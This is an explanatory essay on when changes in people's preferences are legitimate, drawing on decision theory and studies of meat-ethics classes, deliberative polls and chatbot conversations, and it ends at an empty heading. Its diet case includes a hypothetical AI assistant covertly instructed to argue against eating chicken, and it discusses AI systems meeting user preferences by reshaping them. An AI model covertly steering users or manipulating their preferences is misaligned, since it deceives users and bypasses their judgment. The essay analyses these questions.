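# When information changes what people want: judging which changes in preference are legitimate

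## What preferences are and how they come to change

A person's preferences change when they come to rank things differently, as when a meat-eater goes off meat or a city-dweller starts wanting a garden. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study these changes. People who work on recommendation feeds and AI assistants have more recently started studying them too, because these systems select much of what their users read and watch, which affects what those users want. The practical problem is to judge which changes are legitimate. Hardly anyone objects when telling people true things changes what they want, as it sometimes does, but most people would object to some other ways of producing the same change.

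### Preference and utility

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from a desire, which concerns a single object and involves no comparison. In *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Bowles (1998) counts values, commitments, habits and addictions as preferences, along with tastes, because they all help explain what people do.

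Many economists use a thinner notion called "revealed preference", which *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes as just a way of organising the choices that an observer has seen or expects to see. This notion is inadequate for judging influence on people, where the concern is with a state of mind that guides choice. What people buy and what they say are only evidence of that state of mind, and what they say can mislead. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) tested a 20-minute film and found that even very large changes in what viewers intended to eat did not change what they ate. Perhaps some viewers guessed the purpose of the study and answered to suit it.

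Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. A person prefers A to B exactly when U(A) is greater than U(B). The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. When an action's outcome is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Suppose a commuter cares only about getting to work on time, and assigns a utility of 10 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. She thinks the bus is punctual on 80 percent of days and the train on 60 percent. The bus has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the train only 6, so she prefers the bus. Then she reads that roadworks will cut the bus's chance of being on time to 30 percent. The bus's expected utility drops to 3, so she switches to the train, although the utilities she assigns to arriving on time and arriving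 late have not changed.

Her preference for the bus was a derived preference because she held it on the basis of a belief about what taking the bus would lead to. A fundamental preference is one that a person does not hold for the sake of another. Suppose the commuter prefers a window seat to an aisle seat and can give no reason except that she likes it. If that liking faded over the years while her beliefs about window seats stayed the same, the utilities of the outcomes themselves would have changed. Some economists have argued that tastes never really change in this way, and that only information and circumstances do.

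### Taking preferences as given

Economists habitually take preferences as given, or "exogenous", which means they start the analysis with people who already want things and do not ask how they came to want them. Bowles traces this habit to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 asked readers to imagine men sprung from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without any dealings with one another. The approach is attractive because, if preferences are stable, an economist can infer them from past choices, predict future choices, and work out whether a policy gives people more of what they want. Alós-Ferrer and Granic note that economists rarely discuss the assumption of stability on which these uses of choice data depend.

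Preferences are endogenous if they depend on the circumstances, institutions or information being studied. This does not mean that people choose them or that anyone can change them at will. Bowles thinks people acquire most preferences much as they acquire an accent. But if a market or a law changes what people want, an economist who ignores this cannot accurately predict its effects or coherently evaluate them. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Kranton (2017) compares this problem to Robert Lucas's criticism of macroeconomic policy analysis, that a policy alters the structure the analyst treated as fixed. Kranton writes that economics has now "(almost) caught up" with Bowles.

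People can change their behaviour without changing their preferences. A tax on chicken makes people buy less of it even if they like it as much as ever. For Bowles, a changed preference continues to explain what people do in situations other than the one that produced it. If people still bought less chicken after the government dropped the tax, they would probably have come to like it less.

### Six routes to a new preference

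The simplest way for a preference to change is for someone to learn a fact. In Bowles's example, a person's enjoyment of ice cream may depend on the belief that it is not fattening, so a nutrition label could end it. Here the content of the information alone explains the change. Information can also change preferences in ways that its content doesn't fully explain. Someone who hears that a friend has died in a motorway crash may lose all pleasure in driving, even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

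Repeated exposure can change a preference without conveying any facts. The review *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* describes a German study by Maier and colleagues, who offered 49 infants a vegetable they liked and one they disliked on alternate days for 16 days. After the eighth exposure, the infants ate about as much of the disliked vegetable as of the liked one, and at nine months their mothers rated 63 percent of the formerly disliked vegetables as liked. The results of *Optimising Repeated Exposure* (Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues, 2021) are harder to interpret. Danish children aged three to six came to like daikon radish more after being served it seven times, but so did a control group who had tasted it only in the test sessions. The researchers conclude that a few tastings may be enough, though something else could also have raised the scores in every group. They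 also mention that serving a food very often can make people tire of it.

Information can also set off this process simply by being repeated. According to research reviewed in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they judge a repeated statement truer than a new one, even when it is labeled as uncertain or as advertising. These effects depend little on whether the information is accurate. A true claim that someone hears thirty times may therefore change a preference partly because it is true and partly because it is familiar.

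Habit formation means that use now increases use later, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, put it in a policy brief. Their experiment, which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, report in full, is a good illustration of Bowles's point about situations. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and offered some of them $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of social media and web browsers over three weeks. While the money lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. In the three weeks after the payments stopped they still used them 19 minutes less, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The incentive had gone and part of its effect remained. The researchers model this with a "stock" of past use:

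sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here x is use in the current period, s is the stock, and ρ (0 ≤ ρ < 1) is the share that carries over. A bigger stock makes further use more attractive, so cutting down today makes the apps less attractive in every later period, by an amount that shrinks each time. Participants predicted this lasting effect fairly well, but they hardly cut down in the weeks before the payments began. Information can start or break a habit by getting a person to do something for the first time, but the person then has to keep doing it.

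Psychologists have long disputed whether choosing a thing makes people like it more. In the classic design, people rate some objects, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again, and the chosen object's rating rises. Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the choice may only reveal a liking that the imprecise first rating missed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that correct for this flaw, with 2,191 participants, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). The effect may also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people rated holiday destinations more highly three years after choosing them, but not when a computer had made the choice.

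Alós-Ferrer and Granic, however, found no such effect in a large experiment with real money. They randomly paired each target lottery with one that was plainly better or plainly worse, so participants' tastes did not determine whether they took or rejected the target. Later, participants picked the targets they had taken about as often as the ones they had rejected. The two results are compatible if choosing changes a preference only when the choice is hard, with something to be said for each option. Such a change needs no new information, though information can prompt people to make the choice. Preferences also depend on how a question is worded. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures convey the same information.

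People also adjust what they want when they have few options. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants. The researchers told people at random that they had done well or badly, mostly on a practice round of a cognitive test. Those told they had done badly played down the value of future success. *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, a Scientific American article by one of the researchers, compares them to Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are probably sour. In these experiments, people adjusted in response to information that did not have to be accurate, since the researchers assigned it at random.

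Of the ways preferences change, growing older depends least on information. According to Kanwal and Tran's survey of the research, adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older adults care more about emotional balance and close relationships. Some of these changes come with new roles such as parenthood. Philosophers often discuss parenthood as a transformative experience, one that teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes what she cares about.

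### Whether a change is legitimate and whether it is good

A change in preference is legitimate if it gives the person no grounds for complaint against whoever caused it. Whether the new preference is good to have is a separate question. A friend's honest stories might give someone a taste for motorcycling, and she would have no grounds to blame the friend if she later broke her leg riding. A clinic that secretly conditioned its patients to hate cigarettes would probably do them good, but they would still have grounds for complaint. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation, which roughly means influencing people by bypassing their judgment, though definitions differ. They hold that how a preference forms matters even when the person would endorse it.

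Asking people afterwards whether a change in their preferences made them better off doesn't settle whether the change was legitimate, because they will answer by the preferences they have now. Suppose someone's utilities were 10 for a chicken dinner and 6 for lentils, and are now 2 for chicken and 7 for lentils. If she eats lentils instead of chicken, she loses 4 points by her old utilities and gains 5 by her new ones. Comparing the 7 she now assigns to lentils with the 10 she once assigned to chicken doesn't help either, because each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. It would be like subtracting a Celsius reading from a Fahrenheit one.

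An influence that fully succeeds in changing what a person wants, whether fairly or unfairly, would therefore tend to leave that person content with the result. But people do sometimes disown what they have come to want. Participants in the social media experiment were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to a tool that limited their own screen time. Regret of this kind is stronger evidence that something went wrong than contentment is that everything went right.

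### The diet case

In a hypothetical example, the diet case, Maya likes chicken and eats it most days. Then she sees accurate information about how farms raise chickens and stops wanting to eat it.

- In version A, she was curious about farming and asked for an article on it.
- In version B, she asked for nothing. A video feed chose clips for her with a single objective, to maximise the time she spent watching, and clips about poultry farms kept her watching. No one at the company had any interest in her diet.
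- In version C, she used an AI assistant for all sorts of errands. Someone had instructed it to argue against eating chicken whenever food came up, and to do so covertly.

The facts are the same in all three versions, and so is the preference she ends up with.

Most real readers are harder to persuade than Maya. In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021) gave 685 students at an American college a pamphlet on either factory farming or puppy mills, then tracked about 200,000 of their meals. Over two academic years the farming pamphlet had no significant overall effect, and the data rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an effect as large as 1.9 percentage points. Men did eat less poultry and fish during the first semester, by 2.4 points, but the difference was gone after two months, and the researchers doubt that the pattern would replicate. They also cite work by Schwitzgebel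 and colleagues in which a university class on the ethics of eating meat did reduce students' meat consumption. Still, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption*, which summarises a meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials, concludes that no persuasive message is a well-validated way of getting people to eat fewer animal products.

The case supposes a strong effect, but it leaves open what kind of change Maya went through. She may always have minded cruelty to animals and only now have learned that her dinners involved it, which would make her new preference derived. Or the footage may have put her off chicken in some way that no belief explains. In versions B and C, familiarity could also have played a part if she kept encountering the same few facts. Anyone who judges the three versions only by the truth of the facts and the merits of the resulting diet has to judge them alike. Someone who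 objects to version C but not to version A must be objecting to something else, perhaps that Maya did not ask or that she did not know anyone was trying to change her mind.

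## Why a rule against changing preferences cannot be kept

A rule that advisers, platforms and AI systems must not change anyone's preferences would have protected Maya in version C. An adviser breaks this rule whenever something the adviser does leads a person to rank two options differently than she otherwise would have, even if the adviser was honest and she is happy with the result.

### The case for the ban

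The ban is attractive partly because anyone applying it can ignore motives and need not decide which preferences are worth having, so a vegan and a cattle farmer could both accept it. It also seems to respect people. *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* (Sunstein, 1993) describes a similar appeal in environmental policy that aims to satisfy whatever desires people have. Because such a policy takes people as they are, its supporters can claim that it is neutral between different ideas of a good life.

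Probably the best argument for the ban is that it removes the temptation to satisfy people by changing what they want. Suppose a music service pays much less for bland background music than for jazz, and its managers look only at how satisfied listeners are. They can pay for the jazz that listeners want, or they can play background music until listeners come to like it, and the satisfaction figures may look the same either way. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that an AI system judged only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences can succeed by changing those preferences. Franklin and colleagues add that this can happen without anyone planning it. A recommender affects what people watch, which affects what they like, and the recommender then adjusts to the new likes.

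### Why nobody can keep it

The commuter switched from the bus to the train because she read about roadworks. If she had instead asked an adviser about the route, a true answer would have changed her preference in the same way, and the adviser would have broken the rule.

A defender of the ban could reply that it should cover only fundamental preferences. The commuter still cares only about getting to work on time, so under this narrower ban the adviser did nothing wrong. The narrower ban is an improvement, but applying it requires knowing which kind of preference changed, and this is often hard to tell with real people.

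Refusing to answer may not let the adviser keep the original rule. If nobody tells the commuter about the roadworks, she goes on preferring the bus. Leaving a preference alone is different from changing it, and a stranger at the bus stop who says nothing has arguably done nothing to her. But she went to the adviser for an answer, and might otherwise have looked up the route herself. Compared with that, the refusal keeps her preferring the bus. A video feed can't even refuse, because it has to play something next.

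Even an adviser who only asks people what they want, and then helps them get it, may influence their preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that the preferences people express depend on whether the researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them, and on the order of survey questions. They conclude that asking about preferences is itself an intervention. Some of these effects may change only the answer and not the state of mind behind it, but the answer may still affect what people do. For example, someone who has just said that she wants the quieter flat may well rent it.

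An adviser who insists on leaving preferences where they are has to control what people find out. In version A, Maya asks an assistant for an article on how farms raise chickens. To be sure of preserving her taste for chicken, the assistant would have to refuse or pick an article that leaves out the upsetting parts. Either way, it would be deciding what she may know in order to control what she wants, which is what the ban was supposed to prevent. She would have a better complaint against that assistant than any she has against one that simply gave her the article.

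Kanwal and Tran call preventing AI systems from influencing human preferences "an implausible goal", and formal work on the problem suggests that under a strict ban, the only permitted policy is often to do nothing. How much this matters depends on how often true information changes what people want. If it rarely did, an adviser could keep the ban most of the time and lose little by it.

### How much ordinary learning changes what people want

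The farming pamphlet that Haile and colleagues handed out had no significant overall effect on what students ate, so we can't assume that facts about farming always change people's diets. A university class seems to do more. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat, and the rest covered charitable giving. Students in the meat groups had to read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch an 11-minute film. Beforehand, Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

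They then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the groups that had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent in the charity groups. Few if any students became vegetarians. The drop seems to have come from many students eating somewhat less meat, and it lasted at least several weeks. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43 percent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the charity groups.

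In the same study, the researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes, and found no difference between the groups. About 10 percent of voucher users in each group bought a meal without meat. This is weak evidence against an effect, because students used only a third of the vouchers. With so few meatless meals bought, an effect as strong as the one in the receipts, measured by the change in the odds, would have been only two or three percentage points, which is too small to detect from the vouchers used. The study's more serious weaknesses are that the researchers could not fully randomise which students joined which group, and that vegetarians led all the discussions of meat.

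Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, addressed the second problem by using teaching assistants with varied diets. Meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases among 113 students who took the class, and did not fall among 226 students who did not take it. The comparison group was not random, but it is reassuring that the result was much the same. The paper also describes an experiment by Jalil and colleagues in economics classes, where a talk on climate and health cut meat from about 58 to 54 percent of purchases, but the effect had nearly disappeared by the end of the academic year.

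None of this establishes which kind of preference changed. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think that argument, emotion and the example of other people could each have contributed, and students' opinions about factory farming were only weakly correlated with what they bought. An adviser also cannot reliably predict the direction of a change. In the first study, students who had read an argument for giving luxury money to charity were less inclined than the others to say they would cut back on luxuries. They may have resented the argument or better understood what they would be giving up.

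Political preferences can change far more. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings and time to discuss the issues, and then survey them again. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas, where they talked in moderated small groups and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Another 844 voters answered the same survey questions without the briefings or discussions.

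The share of participating Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65 percent before the weekend to 34 percent afterwards. Republican support for protecting immigrants who had arrived illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 percent. The control group hardly changed. Participants gave their final answers in confidence and never voted as a group, which makes it less likely that they were just going along with others. The discussion made little difference on some questions, and neither party's average view of a Green New Deal changed significantly.

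It is less clear how long such changes last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote. But according to a PolicyEd teaching guide (2022), participants eventually returned to their old views. Even a temporary change would break the ban while it lasted.

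Fishkin and colleagues mention that in earlier polls that separated information from discussion, people who received the information but did not discuss it changed their opinions little or not at all. This fits the result with the pamphlets and suggests that an adviser who only hands out facts will often leave preferences unchanged, which might reassure a defender of the ban. But people also talk things over with advisers, and now with AI assistants. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six widely used chatbots. Most participants discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. No one told the chatbots to persuade anybody. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views.

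The average shifts tended to go the same way as in the deliberative polls, and the researchers found no such pattern among people who had talked about travel. Unlike the polls, though, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. So a conversation with a chatbot may work differently from a weekend of discussion with strangers, even where it pushes opinion in the same direction. The experiment does show that a chatbot with no instructions to persuade can break the ban on changing preferences in an ordinary ten-minute chat.

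### Why the state cannot take preferences as given

An influencer has to supply other things besides information in one form or another. Sunstein argues that laws, too, shape the preferences that lawmakers are meant to respect. His argument concerns entitlements, which are legal rights to have or do something, such as a factory's right to emit smoke or its neighbours' right to clean air. According to a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase, who gets such a right first does not affect the final outcome if bargaining costs nothing. If the factory values the right more than its neighbours do, it will end up with it, buying it from them if necessary.

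That holds only if people value a right equally whether or not they already have it, and there is a lot of evidence that they don't. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, and let them swap. Of those given a mug, 89 percent kept it, but only 10 percent of those given chocolate were willing to trade it for a mug. A third group, given neither, could choose between them, and 56 percent took the chocolate. In a survey, duck hunters said they would pay $247 on average to prevent the loss of a habitat, but would want at least $1,044 to agree to it.

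The gap between what owners ask for something and what buyers offer can arise without a change of preference. Owning a valuable right makes a person richer, which can raise the price they ask, and a seller may ask for more than they would accept as a bargaining tactic. Sunstein accepts this but doubts that these explanations are enough, and they don't fit a direct swap between a mug and a chocolate bar very well. The gap tends to shrink when people trade repeatedly, though it rarely disappears.

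If owning a right makes people value it more, a government that wants to give the right to whoever values it most "does not know what preferences are until it has acted", in Sunstein's words. It can't avoid this problem by doing nothing. If the law is silent about smoke from trains and people living by the line try to block it, the police will remove them, so the railway in effect has a right to pollute, and the state enforces it. To avoid assigning rights, the state would have to stop enforcing any.

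Laws don't determine everything people want, and Sunstein says that some preferences rest on social norms that don't depend on the law. The claim is that when preferences do depend on the starting point, nobody can use them to choose it. App designers are in a similar position when they decide whether the next video plays automatically, since users may get used to either setting. Unlike a state, though, they can choose not to release the app.

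### Three narrower bans

A narrower rule could forbid only intended changes. It would forbid version C, where someone set out to turn Maya against chicken, but allow version B, because the company had no interest in her diet. It would also allow any recommender that changes people's tastes as a side effect of keeping them watching, however large the effect.

A ban on intended change would also forbid much that people value. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately try to teach children fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to put people off smoking. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they hope their students will act somewhat differently, and better, after taking their courses. Anyone who argues honestly with a friend about politics would hope for a similar change.

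Another option is to forbid changes that benefit the influencer, but that would rule out some acceptable changes too. A piano teacher gains when a pupil falls in love with music and signs up for another year, and the pupil has nothing to complain about. It is still reasonable to be suspicious when an adviser stands to gain. Franklin and colleagues discuss a related idea, the economist Richard Thaler's advice to "nudge, not sludge", where sludge means techniques that serve the interests of the people using them and not those of the people they are used on.

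Meanwhile, an influencer with nothing to gain could do as he liked. The rule would allow version C if the person behind it was a campaigner who cared only about chickens, but forbid it if he sold lentils. Maya would have the same complaint in either case, that the assistant was secretly trying to influence her. The rule would also have to specify whether the profit must come from the change itself, because in version B the company profited from the time Maya spent watching, but not from her giving up chicken. Thaler's idea avoids some of these problems because it also takes into account whether the influence is good for the person. But then someone has to decide what is good for her, and the original ban was attractive partly because it didn't require that decision.

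The third option is to forbid any change that the person did not ask for. Taken literally, this rule forbids version A along with the others, even though it seems to explain why only version A is fine. Maya asked for an article, but she did not ask to stop wanting chicken. People seldom know in advance how information will affect them, so they can rarely ask for the change itself. If asking for the information is enough, the rule allows version A but still forbids a doctor to mention a risk that the patient has never heard of and so cannot ask about.

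Asking for help to change a preference does not make every way of changing it acceptable. A smoker might ask an assistant to help him lose his taste for cigarettes, and the assistant might do it by making up a diagnosis. He could still object to the lie, even though it produced the change he wanted.

Combining the three conditions doesn't help much. A rule that forbids a change only when it is intended, profitable and unrequested would allow what the unselfish campaigner does in version C. If any one of the conditions is enough, the rule would forbid most teaching. A limit on how far preferences may move would need a baseline to measure from. Still, intention, profit and the lack of a request are good reasons to look more closely at how an influence worked, even though none of them settles whether it was legitimate.

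### The wrong of preventing a change

The objections so far are that the ban is unworkable and that trying to keep it leads to withholding and distorting information. Another is that preventing a legitimate change can itself be a wrong. The legitimacy of the change isn't enough to make preventing it wrong. A man could legitimately take up the cello, but his neighbours don't wrong him by failing to suggest it.

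The case is different when someone uses power over a person's surroundings to keep that person's preferences from changing. If a government stopped its citizens from studying other religions or learning an art, in case they came to care about new things, most people would call it authoritarian even if every citizen was content. One explanation is that the government is using its power arbitrarily. Another is that people have a claim to shape their own lives, which includes finding out what else they might care about. John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech suggests a third explanation, that people have often been wrong about what is worth wanting and so need room to discover their mistakes.

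An influencer can also cause lock-in, where a person's preferences stay the same when they would otherwise have changed, without forbidding anything. Suppose a reading app recommends only crime novels to a man who has never read anything else. He can read whatever he likes, but if he relies on the app, he may never find out that he would have loved poetry. One app with narrow recommendations is a minor matter, since he can find other books at the library. He would have a much stronger complaint if the same system also chose his news, his music and the people he met, and if its makers had built it to keep his tastes as they were.

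Some people would object that a person has good reason to protect her deepest values from any change, and that what looks like a welcome change of values is really a change in how she pursues the values she already has. Even if they are right, she needs to be free to revise everything that depends on those values, and few people could say with confidence which of their preferences are the deepest. Maya might have said that she simply liked chicken, until she read the article and found that she minded how the birds lived.

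## Telling a changed belief from a changed want

One way to repair the ban is to allow changes in preference that follow from better beliefs and forbid changes to fundamental preferences. An adviser could then tell the commuter about the roadworks, but a company could not use an app to make her stop caring about punctuality. The repaired rule keeps much of the original's appeal, since influencers could only help people pursue their basic aims, not change them. But anyone applying the rule has to work out whether a person's beliefs changed or their basic aims did.

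### Two ways to reverse a choice

Economists usually separate beliefs from wants using Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, which divides a decision into acts, states and outcomes. In an example from the philosopher Thoma, the acts are moving onto a boat and staying in one's home town. The states are conditions outside the person's control that affect how things turn out, here whether the boat is seaworthy. An outcome is what an act leads to in a given state, such as life on a boat with storm damage.

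The person assigns a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, and together these determine each act's expected utility, as they did for the commuter's bus and train.

Preferences between acts are derived here from preferences between outcomes. If the options stay the same, a preference between two acts can reverse only because the probabilities or the utilities changed.

In the diet case, suppose Maya values the taste of chicken at 10 and a lentil dinner at 6. Serious suffering by the bird counts as minus 10, so chicken from a bird that suffered is worth 0 to her. At first she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the bird suffered, so chicken scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and she eats it. If the article raises her estimate to 80 percent, chicken scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, and she switches to lentils.

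Now suppose her estimate stays at 20 percent but she comes to care more about suffering, so that it counts as −25. Chicken from a bird that suffered is now worth −15, and chicken overall scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−15) = 5. Again, she switches to lentils.

| | Probability of suffering | Weight on suffering | Chicken | Lentils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Only her belief changes | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
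| Only the weight changes | 0.2 | 25 | 5 | 6 |

The repaired rule would allow the change in her belief, provided the new estimate was better than the old one, and would forbid the change in the weight.

Richard Jeffrey's framework, from 1965, doesn't separate acts, states and outcomes. People have probabilities and desirabilities for propositions, which are statements that may be true or false, including statements about what they do. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true:

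V(chicken) = P(suffering | chicken) × V(chicken and suffering) + P(no suffering | chicken) × V(chicken and no suffering)

With Maya's original numbers this also comes to 8. But Jeffrey's framework, unlike Savage's, can represent preferences between states. For example, Maya may prefer that farms treat their birds well, whatever she has for dinner.

This flexibility makes the repaired rule harder to apply. Jeffrey puts all of Maya's preferences on one scale, which doesn't mark any of them as fundamental. A judge would have to identify the fundamental ones in another way, perhaps by asking her which things she wants for the sake of other things. In this framework, even a complete list of someone's preferences can be compatible with different beliefs, because the preferences do not determine a single probability function, as Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory*.

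### Which change it was

A shopkeeper who sees Maya buy lentils can't tell which of the two changes she went through. Chicken beats lentils by 4 points on taste, so she buys chicken as long as the probability of suffering multiplied by its weight is less than 4. If nothing else has changed, her switch to lentils shows that this figure has risen above 4, but not whether the probability or the weight rose. Her liking for the taste of chicken may also have changed. If the footage had reduced the value she puts on it to 5, chicken would score 3 with her original belief and weight.

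Economists who rely on revealed preference might reply that there is nothing to find out beyond a person's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists disagree and treat a preference as a kind of judgment that explains choices. The repaired rule needs something like this second view. Otherwise, a judge who knew all of Maya's choices could still have two equally good accounts of her, only one of which would break the rule.

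Well-chosen further choices can help narrow down the explanations. Maya could first be offered chicken that she is certain came from a well-treated bird. If she values the taste at 10, she will eat it however much she minds suffering, but if the footage has put her off the taste, she will still take the lentils. She could then be offered chicken from a farm where an inspector she trusts puts the chance of suffering at 30 percent. If suffering still counts as minus 10, this chicken scores 7 and she eats it. If suffering now counts as minus 25, it scores 2.5 and she refuses. This second test works only if the inspector's figure is between 16 and 40 percent, because outside that range she would make the same choice with either weight.

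Her behaviour elsewhere is also evidence. If she minds animal suffering more than before, she will probably pay more for free-range eggs as well, even though she has known for years how farms keep laying hens. If she has only learned something about chickens raised for meat, she may keep buying the same eggs. The evidence is imperfect because what she learned about one kind of farm may reasonably make her more suspicious of others.

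A researcher could simply ask Maya, before and after she reads the article, how likely she thinks it is that the birds suffer. But she may answer carelessly, and answers vary somewhat at random anyway, so economists often prefer to infer beliefs from bets. If Maya would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the birds suffer, she presumably thinks the chance is about 20 percent.

Baccelli (2017) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that bets can mislead when people care about the event they are betting on. Suppose an expert on a country's politics thinks a candidate will win, but believes his victory would be such a disaster that no prize would matter to her if it happened. She won't bet on him, and an observer will wrongly infer that she expects him to lose.

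In another of Baccelli's examples, a surgeon, Mr. Smith, thinks that his wife's operation is equally likely to cure her or kill her. A prize of x is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies, because her death would make him more cautious. He can bet on the operation failing, or on an event that has a one in ten chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of 100, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the other bet 0.1 × 100 = 10, so his choice suggests that he thinks failure is less likely than the other event. With a prize of 9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, and his choice suggests the opposite, though his beliefs are the same in both cases. Maya's bets could mislead in a similar way if winning money because a bird had suffered gave her no pleasure.

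Baccelli concludes that solving this problem requires evidence about preferences that actual choices can't reveal, such as what people would prefer in hypothetical situations that nobody could offer them. Choices may sometimes be enough, though. Mononen proves in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that choices can often identify both beliefs and utilities uniquely if people depart from expected utility, as some do when they don't know the odds. But the proof assumes a much wider range of choices under uncertainty than anyone could learn from Maya's shopping.

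### Do tastes ever change?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) recommend explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, skills or information, rather than by changes in taste. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

People can change what they buy without changing what they ultimately want. A concertgoer buys tickets, but she wants the appreciation of music, which she produces from tickets, time and her skill as a listener. Listening makes her more skilled, so she gets more appreciation from each hour. She may then go to more concerts even though her taste for music appreciation hasn't changed. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces the euphoria a user gets from each dose, so a user who is unwilling to give up much euphoria buys more heroin and still ends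 up with less euphoria. Habit formation on social media might have a similar explanation, with past use affecting what people get out of another hour on the app.

Stigler and Becker apply this view even to advertising, which seems to be the hardest case because many people think its whole purpose is to create new wants. They argue that advertising changes what consumers believe they will get from a product, "correctly or incorrectly". They also doubt that anyone can separate informative from persuasive advertising by its content, since an honest offer to sell a dollar bill for ten cents would be highly persuasive.

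If tastes never change, the part of the repaired rule that protects fundamental preferences never applies, and the rule forbids only changes that come from worse beliefs. But Stigler and Becker say that their thesis that tastes are fixed has no direct proof, and that economists should adopt it if it leads to better explanations. So a judge can doubt that Maya's tastes stayed the same even if an economist has good reason to assume stable tastes when predicting cigarette sales.

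Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives an example that suits their view. Someone prefers a rollercoaster to a steam train at twenty, but prefers the train at ninety. She may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only her body has changed. Pettigrew contrasts her with someone deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers a life with time for his close friends and for an evening club he helps run for cognitively disabled adults. He knows that if he adopts, he will come to prefer spending most of that time on the child. Pettigrew asks what this person could want throughout that would explain both preferences, as wanting physical pleasure does in the first case.

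It seems more natural to accept that he will come to care about something new than to explain the change by saying he has always wanted a meaningful life. Almost any change of heart would fit that explanation, and it doesn't show why the same evening at the club should mean less to him than it did. Some other changes are also hard to explain by information. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) repeats a list of causes from earlier research that includes conditioning, satiation and maturation, and Kanwal and Tran add that preferences can change simply with time.

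Still, Stigler and Becker's method can be right about a particular case. Maya's weight on serious suffering seemed to rise from 10 to 25 without any change in her beliefs. But suppose she gives brief suffering a weight of 5 and prolonged suffering a weight of 30. She used to think that 80 percent of the birds that suffered seriously did so only briefly, which gives an average weight of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10. The footage convinces her that only 20 percent do, which raises the average to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25. On this account, her belief about how long birds suffer changed, but her fundamental preferences did not.

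So a judge could reach opposite verdicts depending on how finely she describes the outcomes. The finer description isn't automatically right, because Maya may never have had a view on how long the suffering lasted. If she did, she can probably say so, and her answer is better evidence than an economist's ability to fit numbers to the finer description.

### The same facts, newly felt

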